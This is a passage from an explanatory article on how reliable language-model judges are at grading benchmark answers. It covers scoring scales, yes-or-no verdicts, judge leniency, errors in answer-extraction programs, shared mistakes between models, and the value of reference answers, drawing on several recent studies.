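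The language of the prompt also affects how much scores shift when the scoring scale changes, even when the answers stay in English. Changing the scale from 0–5 to 0–10 moved 12.7% of GPQA scores by more than 10 points with Korean instructions, compared with 6.9% with English instructions.

On the ordinary 0-to-5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave the top mark to 1,801 of the 2,284 answers (78.9%), so its scores do not distinguish among those answers. Other studies find similar clustering at the top of the scale.

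### The order of eight candidates

Kim and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini rate answers from eight candidates on MATH-500 and Arena-Hard, using six of the thirteen scales. The order of the candidates was the same every time.

The stable order across scales is reassuring, though the candidates were far apart. On MATH-500 with the 0-to-5 scale, the means ran from 52.2 for Llama-3.1-8B to 97.8 for GPT-5-mini, and the two closest candidates differed by 1.8 points. Changing the scale moved the average of all eight by at most 2.7 points, and mostly moved them together. Two versions of one model, half a point apart, would be a harder test. The paper also doesn't report the candidates' accuracy, so we can't tell whether the stable order matches their order by accuracy.

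The absolute scores are hard to trust because GPT-5-mini's mean on MATH-500 is 86.5 in the experiment with thirteen scales and 97.8 in the comparison of candidates, even though both used the same judge and the same 0-to-5 scale. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is larger than any effect of changing the scale on that benchmark.

### Yes-or-no verdicts on very hard questions

Asking the judge a yes-or-no question avoids the need to choose a rating scale. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested such verdicts on 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions on many subjects, excluding multiple-choice questions and those that need an image. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the questions. Each judge saw the question, Gemini's answer and the gold label, and returned "true" or "false".

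Ten models served as judges, each with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 judge designs and 36,000 verdicts. On average, 96.5% of the verdicts were right, and the designs ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%. The judges did not need to be able to answer the questions themselves.

Reasoning effort made almost no difference, with 96.4% at the low setting and 96.5% at medium. This is not very surprising, since comparing two final answers rarely takes much reasoning.

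The judges differed much more in leniency, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff define as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong acceptances. Leniency averaged 68.0% and ranged from 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. It matters because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections offset each other in judged accuracy, as in the earlier example. The difference between the two can be calculated for each judge from the published error counts and leniency rates. Each judge in the table gave 3,600 verdicts over its six designs.

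| Judge | Verdicts that were right | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | Error in judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120b | 97.9% | 32 | 42 | −0.3 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4% | 57 | 72 | −0.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.3% | 105 | 28 | +2.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.6% | 65 | 93 | −0.8 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.1% | 208 | 6 | +5.6 points |

Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro make almost the same number of errors, but Sonnet would overstate the candidate's accuracy by about 2 points, while DeepSeek's estimate would be very close. Gemini 3.7 Flash would overstate the accuracy by more than 5 points. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that Gemini may favor the answers because they come from another Google model, but they tested only one candidate, so they could not separate this from general leniency.

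### A stricter prompt can ask a different question

The prompt also had a large effect on leniency. The shortest prompt gave little more than the task. The middle one added instructions and four examples, and the longest had detailed rules, a step-by-step procedure and 14 examples. Leniency fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest, while accuracy stayed about the same (96.6% and 96.0%).

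The long prompt made the judges less lenient mostly by making them reject more correct answers. Out of 12,000 verdicts with each prompt, wrong acceptances fell by a quarter, from about 330 to 249, while wrong rejections tripled, from about 76 to 226. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrong acceptances rose slightly, from 19 to 22 out of 1,200, and wrong rejections rose from 4 to 54.

The wording of the long prompt probably explains this. It instructs the judge to check that the reasoning is sound and to reject any response with a critical error, even if the final answer looks plausible. Accuracy depends only on the final answer, so a judge that follows these instructions will sometimes reject an answer that matches the gold label, and the study counts that as an error. An evaluator who wants a substitute for accuracy should tell the judge to compare only the final answers.

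### How far to trust the 96.5%

Vaugrante and Hagendorff took most of their correctness labels for the 600 answers from the judges themselves. If at least 90% of the 60 judge designs agreed on whether an answer was correct, the majority verdict became the label. They labeled the rest by hand.

| Group of answers | Number | Accuracy of the judges |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 designs agreed | 429 | 100% by construction |
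| At least 90% agreed | 124 | 96.5% |
| Less than 90% agreed, settled by hand | 47 | 64.4% |

The method cannot find an error where all the judges agreed. If they had all been wrong about 12 of those 429 answers, the true average would be 94.5%. The paper acknowledges that this weakens its results on accuracy. Models learn from similar text, so shared mistakes are plausible, but it is hard to see why ten models from different companies would often misread the same answer in the same way when they are given the gold label.

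The 47 disputed answers are 8% of the set but account for 79% of the recorded errors. On these answers, the best judge, gpt-oss 120b, was right 81.4% of the time, and Gemini 3.7 Flash was right only 33.7% of the time. Two judge designs that differed only in the model disagreed on 36.5% of them. A judge with the answer key is therefore very reliable on most answers but quite unreliable on a small group. An evaluator can find that group with little effort by running two or three different judges and reading the answers on which they disagree.

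### When the marking program is wrong

The marking program can also be wrong, as in the earlier example of "seventy-two" written in words. It can fail to find the final answer, or find it but fail to match it to the correct answer.

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured how often this happens. They ran 36 open models with up to 70 billion parameters on 15 benchmarks. They prompted each model to reason freely and end with "Final answer:" followed by its answer. A program searched for that phrase and compared the text after it with the gold label, using a special tool to match mathematical expressions.

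To check the program, they used true-or-false labels from Nemotron-Super-v1.5, a language model that was given the right answer. They then compared several marking methods with these labels. The last row shows the share of answers labelled correct, which is also the score a judge would get by accepting every answer.

| Marking method | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with extraction rules | 89.0% | 94.4% | 73.3% |
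| Qwen-3 14B, yes or no | 99.1% | 99.0% | 93.6% |
| Gemma-3 12B, yes or no | 99.4% | 98.6% | 94.1% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, yes or no | 50.2% | 71.2% | 58.7% |
| Accepting every answer | 76.2% | 73.6% | 60.2% |

The program was wrong about one time in nine on ARC-Challenge, where the answer is a single letter. It did better on GSM8K, because the answers are plain numbers, but was wrong more than a quarter of the time on MATH, where they can be long expressions. The mid-sized judges made far fewer errors on all three. The smallest judge did worse than one that accepts every answer, so a model can be too weak to use the answer key. Letting the judges reason before the verdict did not improve their accuracy, and neither did increasing their size much beyond 10 billion parameters.

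The labels come from a language model and could favor other language models, so eleven people independently marked 3,212 of the answers. They agreed with Nemotron on 96.4% of the ARC-Challenge answers and 99.1% of the GSM8K answers, which limits the possible bias. Suppose the program was right and Qwen-3 14B was wrong every time Nemotron and the people disagreed on ARC-Challenge. The program would rise to 92.6% and Qwen-3 14B would fall to 95.5%, so the judge would still be ahead. These limits are approximate because the sample averages only about 200 answers per benchmark.

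Of the 80 disagreements between Nemotron and the human graders, a third were ambiguous cases, 19% happened because a person misread the answer, and 17% happened because Nemotron misread it.

### Extraction errors change the ranking of models

The program's errors depend heavily on the candidate's answering habits, so they matter more than if they lowered every model's score equally. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the program understated the accuracy of Qwen-3 32B by 23.8 points, almost entirely because the extracted text did not match exactly. The four Gemma-3 models lost or gained less than half a point. As a result, Qwen-3 32B fell almost 18 places in the ranking of 36 models, and Gemma-3 4B rose by 6.

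On open-ended mathematics, Llama-3 70B lost 30.4 points, mainly because of missing answers. More than 60% of its responses did not follow the required format, which included writing "Final answer:". A reader of the leaderboard would mistake what was mostly a formatting problem for poor mathematical ability.

Stricter instructions can do more harm than the errors they prevent. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues told the candidate models to reply with only the final answer, average accuracy on GSM8K fell from 73.6% to 43.1%, because the models could no longer write out their working.

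Using a judge only when the program finds no answer takes less compute than judging every answer, but it leaves most of the errors in place. One study tested this with its own small judge, a BERT-style model with 210 million parameters trained on a million labeled answers. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the program alone was right 88.8% of the time, the combination 90.5% and the small judge alone 97.7%. The combination doesn't correct cases where the program extracts something but compares it incorrectly, because the judge never sees them.

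The task is simple enough that the small judge matches judges up to 70 times its size. When the researchers trained the small judge without showing it the questions, its accuracy fell only from 97.7% to 97.3% on multiple choice and stayed at 93.9% on mathematics.

### Rules that work, and how often they apply

Extraction rules can be very accurate when the answer is easy to find. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) compared rules with a judge on mathematics questions from the Korean college entrance examination. The judge, GPT-5, was given the gold answer and checked only whether the response's final answer was equivalent to it. The comparison used 95,072 responses to the 227 questions whose answer is a whole number.

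The rules found a final answer in 70,431 responses, and on these the rules and the judge agreed 99.31% of the time. The 483 disagreements are very unevenly spread:

| How the rule found the answer | Responses | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| In a box command, or as the whole response | 44,982 | 20 |
| After an answer-like phrase, or on the last line | 25,449 | 463 |

Park and colleagues report that in the typical disagreement, the rule had extracted an intermediate number from a long solution, while the judge had used the stated answer. This also explains why the judge looks lenient in the raw counts, where it accepted the answer in 351 of the 483 disagreements. When the rule extracts the wrong number, it usually marks a right answer wrong, and the judge disagrees by correctly accepting it.

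These results fit with those of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues better than the percentages suggest. The 99.31% leaves out the 24,641 responses, about a quarter of the total, in which the rules found no answer. Counting those as wrong would give a very different accuracy from passing them to a judge. The check also leaves out the 112 questions with fractions, expressions and other kinds of answer, where exact matching is hardest and a judge is most useful. The judge may be just as good on those questions, but it wasn't tested on them here.

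When the scoring program disagrees with a judge that has the answer key, both studies suggest reading a sample of the cases before deciding which is at fault. On tasks like these, it will often be the program.

### What a scale adds to a yes or a no

A yes-or-no verdict is a two-point scale, so it also has an AUROC, equal to the average of sensitivity and specificity. A judge that accepts 97% of right answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones has an AUROC of 0.935, about the same as GPT-5.4's ratings in the study by Kim and colleagues. A fair comparison would have one judge give both a rating and a verdict on the same answers. None of these four studies did that, so it is still unclear whether the extra points on a rating scale help to separate right answers from wrong ones.

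There is some reason to expect that intermediate scores add little. When Kim and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reserve the maximum score for fully correct answers, it gave the maximum to between 70% and 71% of the AIME answers on each of three unusual scales. Its mean score on the normal 0-to-5 scale was equivalent to 70.7 out of 100. The prompts differ, but the match suggests that nearly all the other answers scored close to zero. On these problems, which have a single whole-number answer, the judge apparently used its scale only to mark answers right or wrong. The small judge that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained behaves similarly. It produces a probability between 0 and 1, and its accuracy hardly changes across a wide range of cut-offs.

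A rating scale also requires a cut-off. JudgeLM, a family of models trained for evaluation in 2023, rates answers from 1 to 10. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested it, they counted anything above 5 as correct. The largest version matched the labels on 44.3% of the GSM8K answers, well below the 73.6% a judge would get by accepting everything. The smallest matched 26.7%, about what a judge would get by rejecting everything. Some of these scores may still have ranked right answers above wrong ones, with the cut-off in the wrong place for this judge. JudgeLM is old, and a current model would surely do better. But the evaluator would still have to find the right cut-off by checking scores against labels, whereas a yes-or-no prompt leaves that decision to the judge.

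The scale is useful where partial credit matters, as in the example of Natalia's clips. Middle scores might also indicate doubtful cases, such as the 47 disputed answers from Humanity's Last Exam, but only if the prompt tells the judge to use them that way.

When a gold label is available and the aim is to measure accuracy, it is better to show the judge the label and ask whether the final answer matches it. An evaluator who also cares about the reasoning can ask for a separate rating of it, with its own instructions.

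## What does a score measure when the judge has no answer key?

The obvious way for a judge without an answer key to grade a multiple-choice question is to work out its own answer and check whether the candidate chose the same one. The score then measures agreement with the judge, which is the same as correctness only when the judge is right.

One ARC question is about which property of a mineral you can determine just by looking at it, and the gold label is luster. If the judge would choose hardness, it rejects a candidate that answers luster and accepts one that answers hardness. It also correctly rejects a candidate that answers mass, but only because mass doesn't match the judge's own wrong answer.

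### Judged accuracy as agreement

A judge that works this way treats each answer in one of four ways:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge's own answer right** | Accepts | Rejects |
| **Judge's own answer wrong** | Rejects | Accepts if both chose the same wrong option |

Judged accuracy is the sum of the two cases that end in acceptance:

judged accuracy = P(both right) + s × P(both wrong)

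Among the questions that both the judge and the candidate get wrong, s is the share on which they choose the same wrong option. If they chose randomly among the three wrong options on a four-option question, s would be one third.

Suppose the judge would get 80% of the questions right, and a candidate with 70% accuracy is right only on questions that the judge also gets right. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time (s = 0.6). They agree on the 70% of questions that the candidate gets right. Both are wrong on the 20% that the judge misses, and they choose the same wrong option on 12% of all questions. The judge marks every matching answer as correct, so the candidate's judged accuracy is 70 + 12 = 82%.

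A candidate with 90% accuracy and the judge are both right on only 80% of questions, because the judge is wrong on 10% that the candidate gets right. Both are wrong on the remaining 10%. They give the same wrong answer on 6% of all questions, and these also count as correct, so the candidate's judged accuracy is 86%. The true gap between the two candidates is 20 points, but the gap in judged accuracy is only 4.

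| Candidate's accuracy | Both right | Both wrong | Judged accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 20% | 72% | +12 points |
| 70% | 70% | 20% | 82% | +12 points |
| 80% | 80% | 20% | 92% | +12 points |
| 90% | 80% | 10% | 86% | −4 points |
| 100% | 80% | 0% | 80% | −20 points |

The candidate that is right on exactly the same questions as the judge gets the highest judged accuracy. A perfect candidate gets 80%, slightly less than the candidate that misses 30% of the questions.

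The error in the last column is the difference between two kinds of mistake:

error = s × P(both wrong) − P(only the candidate right)

The first term counts the wrong answers the judge accepts, and the second counts the right answers it rejects. A weaker candidate gains from the first and, in this example, loses nothing from the second.

The judge's error rates also change with the candidate. It accepts every right answer from the 70% candidate and rejects 60% of the wrong ones. For the 90% candidate, those rates fall to 89% and 40%. The correction based on sensitivity and specificity assumes both rates stay the same, so rates measured on one candidate could give a badly wrong estimate for another.

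### What the example assumes

The formula assumes that the judge reaches the same answer when judging as it would when taking the test, and that it accepts a candidate's answer exactly when that answer matches its own. A judge violates these assumptions if the candidate's answer can sway it, or if it gives a 3 on a five-point scale when in doubt. On that scale, the formula gives the rescaled mean only if the judge scores a match as 5 and a mismatch as 1.

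The example also assumes that s is the same for every candidate and that the judge's right answers overlap as much as possible with the candidate's. If their right answers were unrelated, the judge and the 70% candidate would both be right on only 56% of questions, and the candidate's judged accuracy would be 59.6%. The 90% candidate's judged accuracy would be 73.2%, so the judge would understate the accuracy of both candidates.

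Real models fall between these extremes, since the same questions are easy for most of them. When s is 0.6, the judge overstates the 70% candidate's accuracy if it is right on more than 89% of the questions the candidate gets right.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured s on a large scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using stored answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM had 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

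| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong option when both models are wrong | 60% | 42.3% |
| Rate expected from random wrong choices | 33.3% | 12.7% |

The 0.6 in the example is therefore the average for a pair of models on HELM, and the figure is higher for more accurate models. In the regression that Kim, Garg and colleagues fitted to the HELM pairs, two models from different companies, each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, choose the same wrong option about 74% of the time. Coming from the same company adds about 2 points on HELM and nearly 7 on Hugging Face.

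Faulty gold labels may explain part of the rise. If the recorded answer to a question is wrong, two good models will tend to agree on the true answer, and the benchmark will count this as a shared mistake. The study doesn't separate such cases from real errors. But weaker models also agree more often than chance predicts, and label errors can hardly explain an average agreement rate of 60%.

Some pairs of models give almost identical answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those questions. If one judged the other by comparing answers, the resulting accuracy score would be above 99%. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models, so an evaluator who deliberately chose a judge from a different company could still have ended up with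 this pair.

To test how such overlap affects judged accuracy, they used the answers of the most accurate HELM model from each company as the key for all the other models. Each judge tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and to understate the accuracy of stronger ones. The example has the same pattern, so real models' right answers evidently overlap enough for the first term of the error to dominate when the candidate is weak.

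The experiment uses real answers, in place of the invented ones above, to show what happens if a judge rewards agreement with its own answers. None of these judges was prompted for a rating, so the experiment does not test whether a prompted judge behaves this way.

### Questions the judge could not answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked whether each judge could solve the questions it was grading. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Three annotators marked each response and failed it if any part was wrong. The researchers then dropped responses without a clear verdict, leaving 1,036.

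Five of the six models then served as judges. Each could reason before replying "correct" or "incorrect", and its verdict was the majority of five attempts. The table shows Cohen's kappa between each judge and the human experts. "Solved" questions are those the judge had answered correctly as a candidate, and "failed" questions are the rest.

| Judge | Solved, no reference | Failed, no reference | Solved, expert reference | Failed, expert reference |
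|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, kappa averages 0.42 on questions the judges solved and 0.12 on those they failed. With an expert's reference, the same judges do well on the same responses, and GPT-4o even does better on the questions it failed than on those it solved. So the drop can't be mainly due to a different mix of right and wrong responses on the failed questions, though kappa depends on that mix and those questions are probably harder for every candidate.

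Krumdick and colleagues also had each judge write its own reference answer and grade with that answer in the prompt. When GPT-4o compared pairs of responses, one right and one wrong, including its own answer raised its kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on the questions it had solved and lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on those it had failed. The judge therefore behaved more like the formula when its own answer was in the prompt.

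A good reference can matter more than a good judge. Krumdick and colleagues report that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, can judge better with expert references than GPT-4o can without them. In the single-answer test, Qwen with expert references has a kappa of about 0.55 on both the questions it solved and the questions it failed. GPT-4o with its own references has a kappa of 0.52 on the questions it solved and 0.13 on those it failed. The two judges didn't fail exactly the same questions, so these figures don't compare identical groups, but the difference on failed questions is very large.

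A reference answer helps the judge when it is correct, and who wrote it matters much less. On questions that GPT-4o had solved, the five judges reached an average kappa of 0.69 with human-written references, 0.61 with human-checked GPT-4o answers, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with references deliberately edited to be wrong. Unchecked references are therefore a risk, and of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers supplied with the MT-Bench questions, 15 were incorrect or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

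Other work supports the idea that the judge's limitation is not knowing the answer. Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, found that models that had answered a question wrongly could still grade answers to it accurately once they had a reference. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge's balanced accuracy on 500 pairs was 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge, and 0.919 with the reference answer instead. Background knowledge alone gave about three quarters of the improvement. Part of the reference's remaining advantage is that the judge can match answers against it, since a correct answer repeats the reference.

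A judge's own answer to a question can interfere with its grading even when it has an answer key. Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with incorrect ones and found that scores became unreliable when the reference conflicted with what the judge model had learned in training. Krumdick and colleagues saw a few cases in which a judge identified a reference as wrong and graded the response correctly. Overriding the reference helps when it is wrong, but a judge strongly disposed to a wrong answer may also override a correct reference.

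### Results on six datasets

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) directly tested judges on ARC, comparing them with other ways to detect false answers without an answer key. They drew 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Besides ARC and GSM8K, these were SVAMP, which has simpler math word problems than GSM8K; CSQA, which has multiple-choice questions about common sense; and NQ-Open and PopQA, which have questions with short factual answers.

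The judge saw a question and a proposed answer, and could reply only "Correct" (scored 1), "Incorrect" (0) or "I am not sure" (0.5). GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro answered the questions, and each judged its own answers and the other's. The table shows results for Gemini's answers. For each dataset, it uses the judge that did better and a cut-off tuned on separate answers from that dataset.

| Dataset | Share of accepted answers that were right | Share of right answers that the judge accepted |
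|---|---|---|
| ARC | 93% | 80% |
| CSQA | 74% | 76% |
| SVAMP | 71% | 52% |
| NQ-Open | 34% | 79% |
| GSM8K | 28% | 43% |
| PopQA | 28% | 86% |

The first column depends heavily on how many of the answers were right to begin with. On SVAMP, 70% of all Gemini's answers were right, so the judge's 71% is hardly an improvement. Together, the three numbers imply that the judge accepted 52% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. This agrees with the better judge's AUROC of 0.51 on SVAMP, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

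On NQ-Open, 28% of the answers were right. By the same calculation, the judge accepted 79% of the right answers and about 60% of the wrong ones. Its scores therefore contained some information about correctness, but it still accepted about two wrong answers for every right one.

The 93% precision on ARC needs the same caution. With that precision and 80% recall, the judge accepts about 24% of the wrong answers if the candidate's accuracy is 80%, and about 54% if it is 90%. A judge can therefore look very reliable on an easy test mainly because the candidate gave few wrong answers for it to accept.

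The prompt probably explains much of the failure on arithmetic. It included an instruction, in capital letters, not to answer the question again, and it gave the judge no space to work through the problem. Models of that period needed to write out their steps to solve such problems, so the judge had no reliable answer of its own to compare with the candidate's. On ARC and CSQA, a model can often choose the right option without writing anything down. Judges that reason about worked solutions, covered in the next section, have a better chance of grading mathematics correctly.

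Even so, measures of the candidate's consistency generally did better than the judges across the six datasets, as did measures based on the probabilities that the candidate assigned to its own words. To measure consistency, Bouchard and Chauhan asked the candidate each question another 15 times and checked how far its answers agreed in meaning. A model that is guessing tends to give a different answer each time, which can be detected without a judge. This method gave an AUROC of 0.88 on SVAMP.

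Repeated answers also don't reveal a mistake that the candidate makes every time, because the candidate then looks certain. A later workshop version of *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, with four candidates instead of two, notes that the best of these methods stop being useful when the repeated answers hardly vary.

Both judges are old, and Bouchard and Chauhan expected newer models or other prompts to do better, so the exact rates are unlikely to hold for current judges. The differences between datasets are more likely to last, because they depend on whether the judge can find the answer under the prompt's conditions.

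### Judges that accept too much

The agreement formula allows for wrong acceptances only where the judge would have made the same mistake. Some judges accept far more than that.

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested how much their judges knew about a task, then varied whether and where a reference answer appeared in the prompt. In three languages, judges without a reference tended to accept wrong answers. Adding the reference changed up to 85% of the correct-or-incorrect decisions in some settings. The changes generally agreed with human verdicts in the subset that Kranti and Vajjala checked.

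The 85% is an extreme rather than a typical rate. If most of the changes in that setting were improvements, the judge had been wrong far more than half the time. This can easily happen when a lenient judge grades a weak candidate. A judge that accepts every answer would misjudge 80% of the answers from a candidate with 20% accuracy.

AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a project at the National University of Singapore, found the same tendency in a task with no answer options to match. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs, and the same fourteen judged whether the feedback was correct. Most accepted nearly all the valid feedback but rejected little of the invalid feedback. A high Elo rating, which is based on people's votes in head-to-head comparisons, did not predict that a model would reject invalid feedback well.

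To account for this generosity, the formula needs another term for wrong answers that the judge accepts even though it would have answered correctly itself. In the worked example, the judge would have been right and the 70% candidate wrong on 10% of all questions. If the judge accepted three in ten of those wrong answers because of the candidate's explanations, judged accuracy would rise from 82% to 85%. The 90% candidate would gain nothing, because it gets no question wrong that the judge gets right. The gap in judged accuracy between the candidates would therefore narrow further, from 4 points to 1.

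### Is checking easier than answering?

A judge may be able to recognize a right answer that it could not have found. Finding the factors of 8,177 by hand takes a while, but anyone can quickly check that 17 × 481 = 8,177. If judging is like this, the judge's own test score is weak evidence of how well it grades.

The formula can include such a judge with one more number. Let t be the share of right answers that the judge accepts even though its own answer would have been wrong:

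judged accuracy = P(both right) + t × P(only the candidate right) + s × P(both wrong)

A judge that checks well has a higher t and a lower s, because it rejects some mistakes it would have made itself. With t at 0.5 and s at 0.3, the candidate with 70% accuracy scores 76% and the one with 90% scores 88%. The 12-point gap is still short of the true 20 but much better than 4.

Whether checking an answer is easier than producing one depends on the type of question. In the factoring example, the answer contains what the judge needs to check it, but a letter on a science test doesn't. To decide whether luster is the right option, the judge has to know what luster is, and that knowledge is enough to answer the question. On an open question, seeing a name might help a judge that couldn't have recalled it, but a multiple-choice test already lists the right answer among the options. If the candidate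 explains its choice, the judge has more to check, but the explanation can also persuade a lenient judge to accept a wrong answer.

The results from Krumdick and colleagues slightly support the objection. A judge that relied entirely on its own answers would reject every right response to a question it had failed. Its kappa on those questions would be zero at best, and below zero if it also accepted wrong responses that matched its own. Kappa on those questions was slightly above zero for all five judges, and with pairs of responses it reached 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.39 for Llama 3.3 70B, so the judges must have recognized some right answers that they had not produced.

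Even that may overstate the benefit of checking. A model was counted as failing a question based on one answer, generated with some randomness, whereas its verdict was the majority of five attempts. A judge that could usually solve the question but slipped once would count as having failed it, and would then grade it well because it could usually solve it. The kappas for single answers, from 0.03 to 0.18, are also far below the 0.56 to 0.81 that the same judges reached with expert references. Checking was at most slightly easier than answering for these models on these questions.

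### Several judges, or a better one

A vote among several judges can make up for gaps in one judge's knowledge only if the judges have different gaps. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 wrong verdicts on health answers by Jev Noul, a model designed as a cheaper alternative to language-model judges. Three language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent of Jev's. Across the datasets in that comparison, the middle verdict of the three never beat the most accurate single judge, and on one dataset it trailed by 12.8 points. The researchers picked that judge after seeing the results, which gives it an advantage, but a panel with independent errors should still have done better.

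A more accurate judge helps more, because under the agreement formula its score can exceed a candidate's accuracy by at most s times the judge's error rate. The best open model on ARC's Challenge set, mentioned earlier, gets 94.5% of the questions right. With s at 0.6, its score for a candidate could be at most 3.3 points too high, compared with 12 for the judge in the worked example. Someone who wants a rough figure for a weak model on a test like ARC could accept a 3.3-point error.

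The judge is less useful for finding a strong candidate's individual mistakes. If a candidate has 80% accuracy and the judge misses only questions that the candidate also misses, the judge accepts about one in six of the candidate's wrong answers. If the candidate is as accurate as the judge and misses the same questions, the judge accepts three in five of the wrong answers. An even better judge misses fewer questions, but its remaining mistakes are the ones that good models tend to share.

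## Do high scores mean correct answers in mathematics?

In mathematics, a judge usually reads every step of a solution, while accuracy depends only on the final number. As in the example of Natalia's clips, a solution with a wrong answer may get a high score because the judge credits the method or misses the mistake.

The judge can also check the steps of a mathematical solution, which it can't do when the answer to a science question is just a letter. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared models as solvers and as judges on nine benchmarks. Relative to how well they solved each task, the models judged answers more accurately on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and AIME than on tests of scientific or general knowledge.

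### Four kinds of solution

In an invented problem, a baker makes 4 trays of 6 rolls and sells 15 rolls. How many are left? The gold label is 9. The last column shows the score from 1 to 5 that a careful judge might give the whole solution.

| Answer | Steps | Solution | Accuracy | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | 4 × 6 = 24 rolls, and 24 − 15 = 9. The answer is 9. | 1 | 5 |
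| Right | Unsound | The baker sells 15 and a tray holds 6, so 15 − 6 = 9. The answer is 9. | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | Sound | 4 × 6 = 24 rolls, and 24 − 15 = 9. The answer is 19. | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong | Unsound | 4 + 6 = 10 rolls, and 15 − 10 = 5. The answer is 5. | 0 | 1 |

Sound steps normally lead to the right answer, so when they end in a wrong one, the cause must be a copying slip like this one, a misread question or a faulty gold label. The solution about Natalia's clips is a borderline case because it contains one addition error.

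Suppose a candidate answers 100 problems and produces 70 solutions of the first kind and 10 of each of the others. Its accuracy is 80%. The judge's AUROC is 0.94 rather than 1 because the ten copying slips score higher than the ten lucky answers. The judge has made no mistake, because its task was to score the solution, and accuracy depends only on the final number.

### Right answers with faulty reasoning

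In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models reach a right answer through bad reasoning. Their benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 new Olympiad-level test problems. About half require finding the best possible constant in an inequality, and the rest require choosing the relation between two expressions from six options.

Five judges mark each solution. One checks the final answer against the key. The other four each look for one type of flaw: arguing from a few convenient numbers, leaving a logical gap, rounding without justification, or miscalculating. A solution passes only if all five judges accept it.

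Adding the four step judges lowered accuracy by up to 65.5 points. With them, OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% and its successor o3 scored about 31%. The drop is probably larger than it would be on other types of problem, because a model can often pick the right relation by trying a = b = c = 1 and two or three other values, without proving anything. Reaching the right number by luck is much harder on GSM8K.

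The step judges also make mistakes. On solutions that people had labeled, three of them were right 91% to 96% of the time, but the one for miscalculations was right only 71% of the time. If the judges made errors at the same rates on the test problems, and every error failed a sound solution, this would explain at most 46 points of the drop (9 + 4 + 4 + 29). At least 19 points would come from real flaws. Using separate judges makes this check possible, because a single score would mix the answer and the four flaws together.

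### Early judges and the answers they saw

In 2023 the main problem was simply that GPT-4 often accepted wrong answers to questions it could solve. In the small test described earlier, Zheng and colleagues also told GPT-4 to reason through the problem before judging, which cut its wrong acceptances from 14 to 6 out of 20. Giving GPT-4 its own answer as a reference cut them to 3.

In one example, GPT-4 solved an elementary problem when asked separately but misjudged it after reading the candidates' answers. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 had a similar weakness. The drop from 6 to 3 fits this explanation, because a judge that works through the problem after reading a wrong solution can still copy the mistake, though a difference of three trials is weak evidence.

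A year later, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) argued that judges break down on hard questions, so they limited *LiveBench* to questions that a program can mark. The mathematics questions came largely from recent competitions, and the best model on them, o1-preview, scored 62.9%. A judge with the same accuracy and no answer key would have lacked a correct answer to compare against for more than a third of the questions.

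Models have since become much better at competition mathematics. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists 2025 AIME scores of 94.3% for GPT-5 and 95.7% for Gemini 3 Pro. Evaluators also now commonly let the judge write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which helped GPT-4 in 2023. A current judge can therefore solve most contest problems, but the solution it is grading may still sway its verdict.

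### Judges on GSM8K

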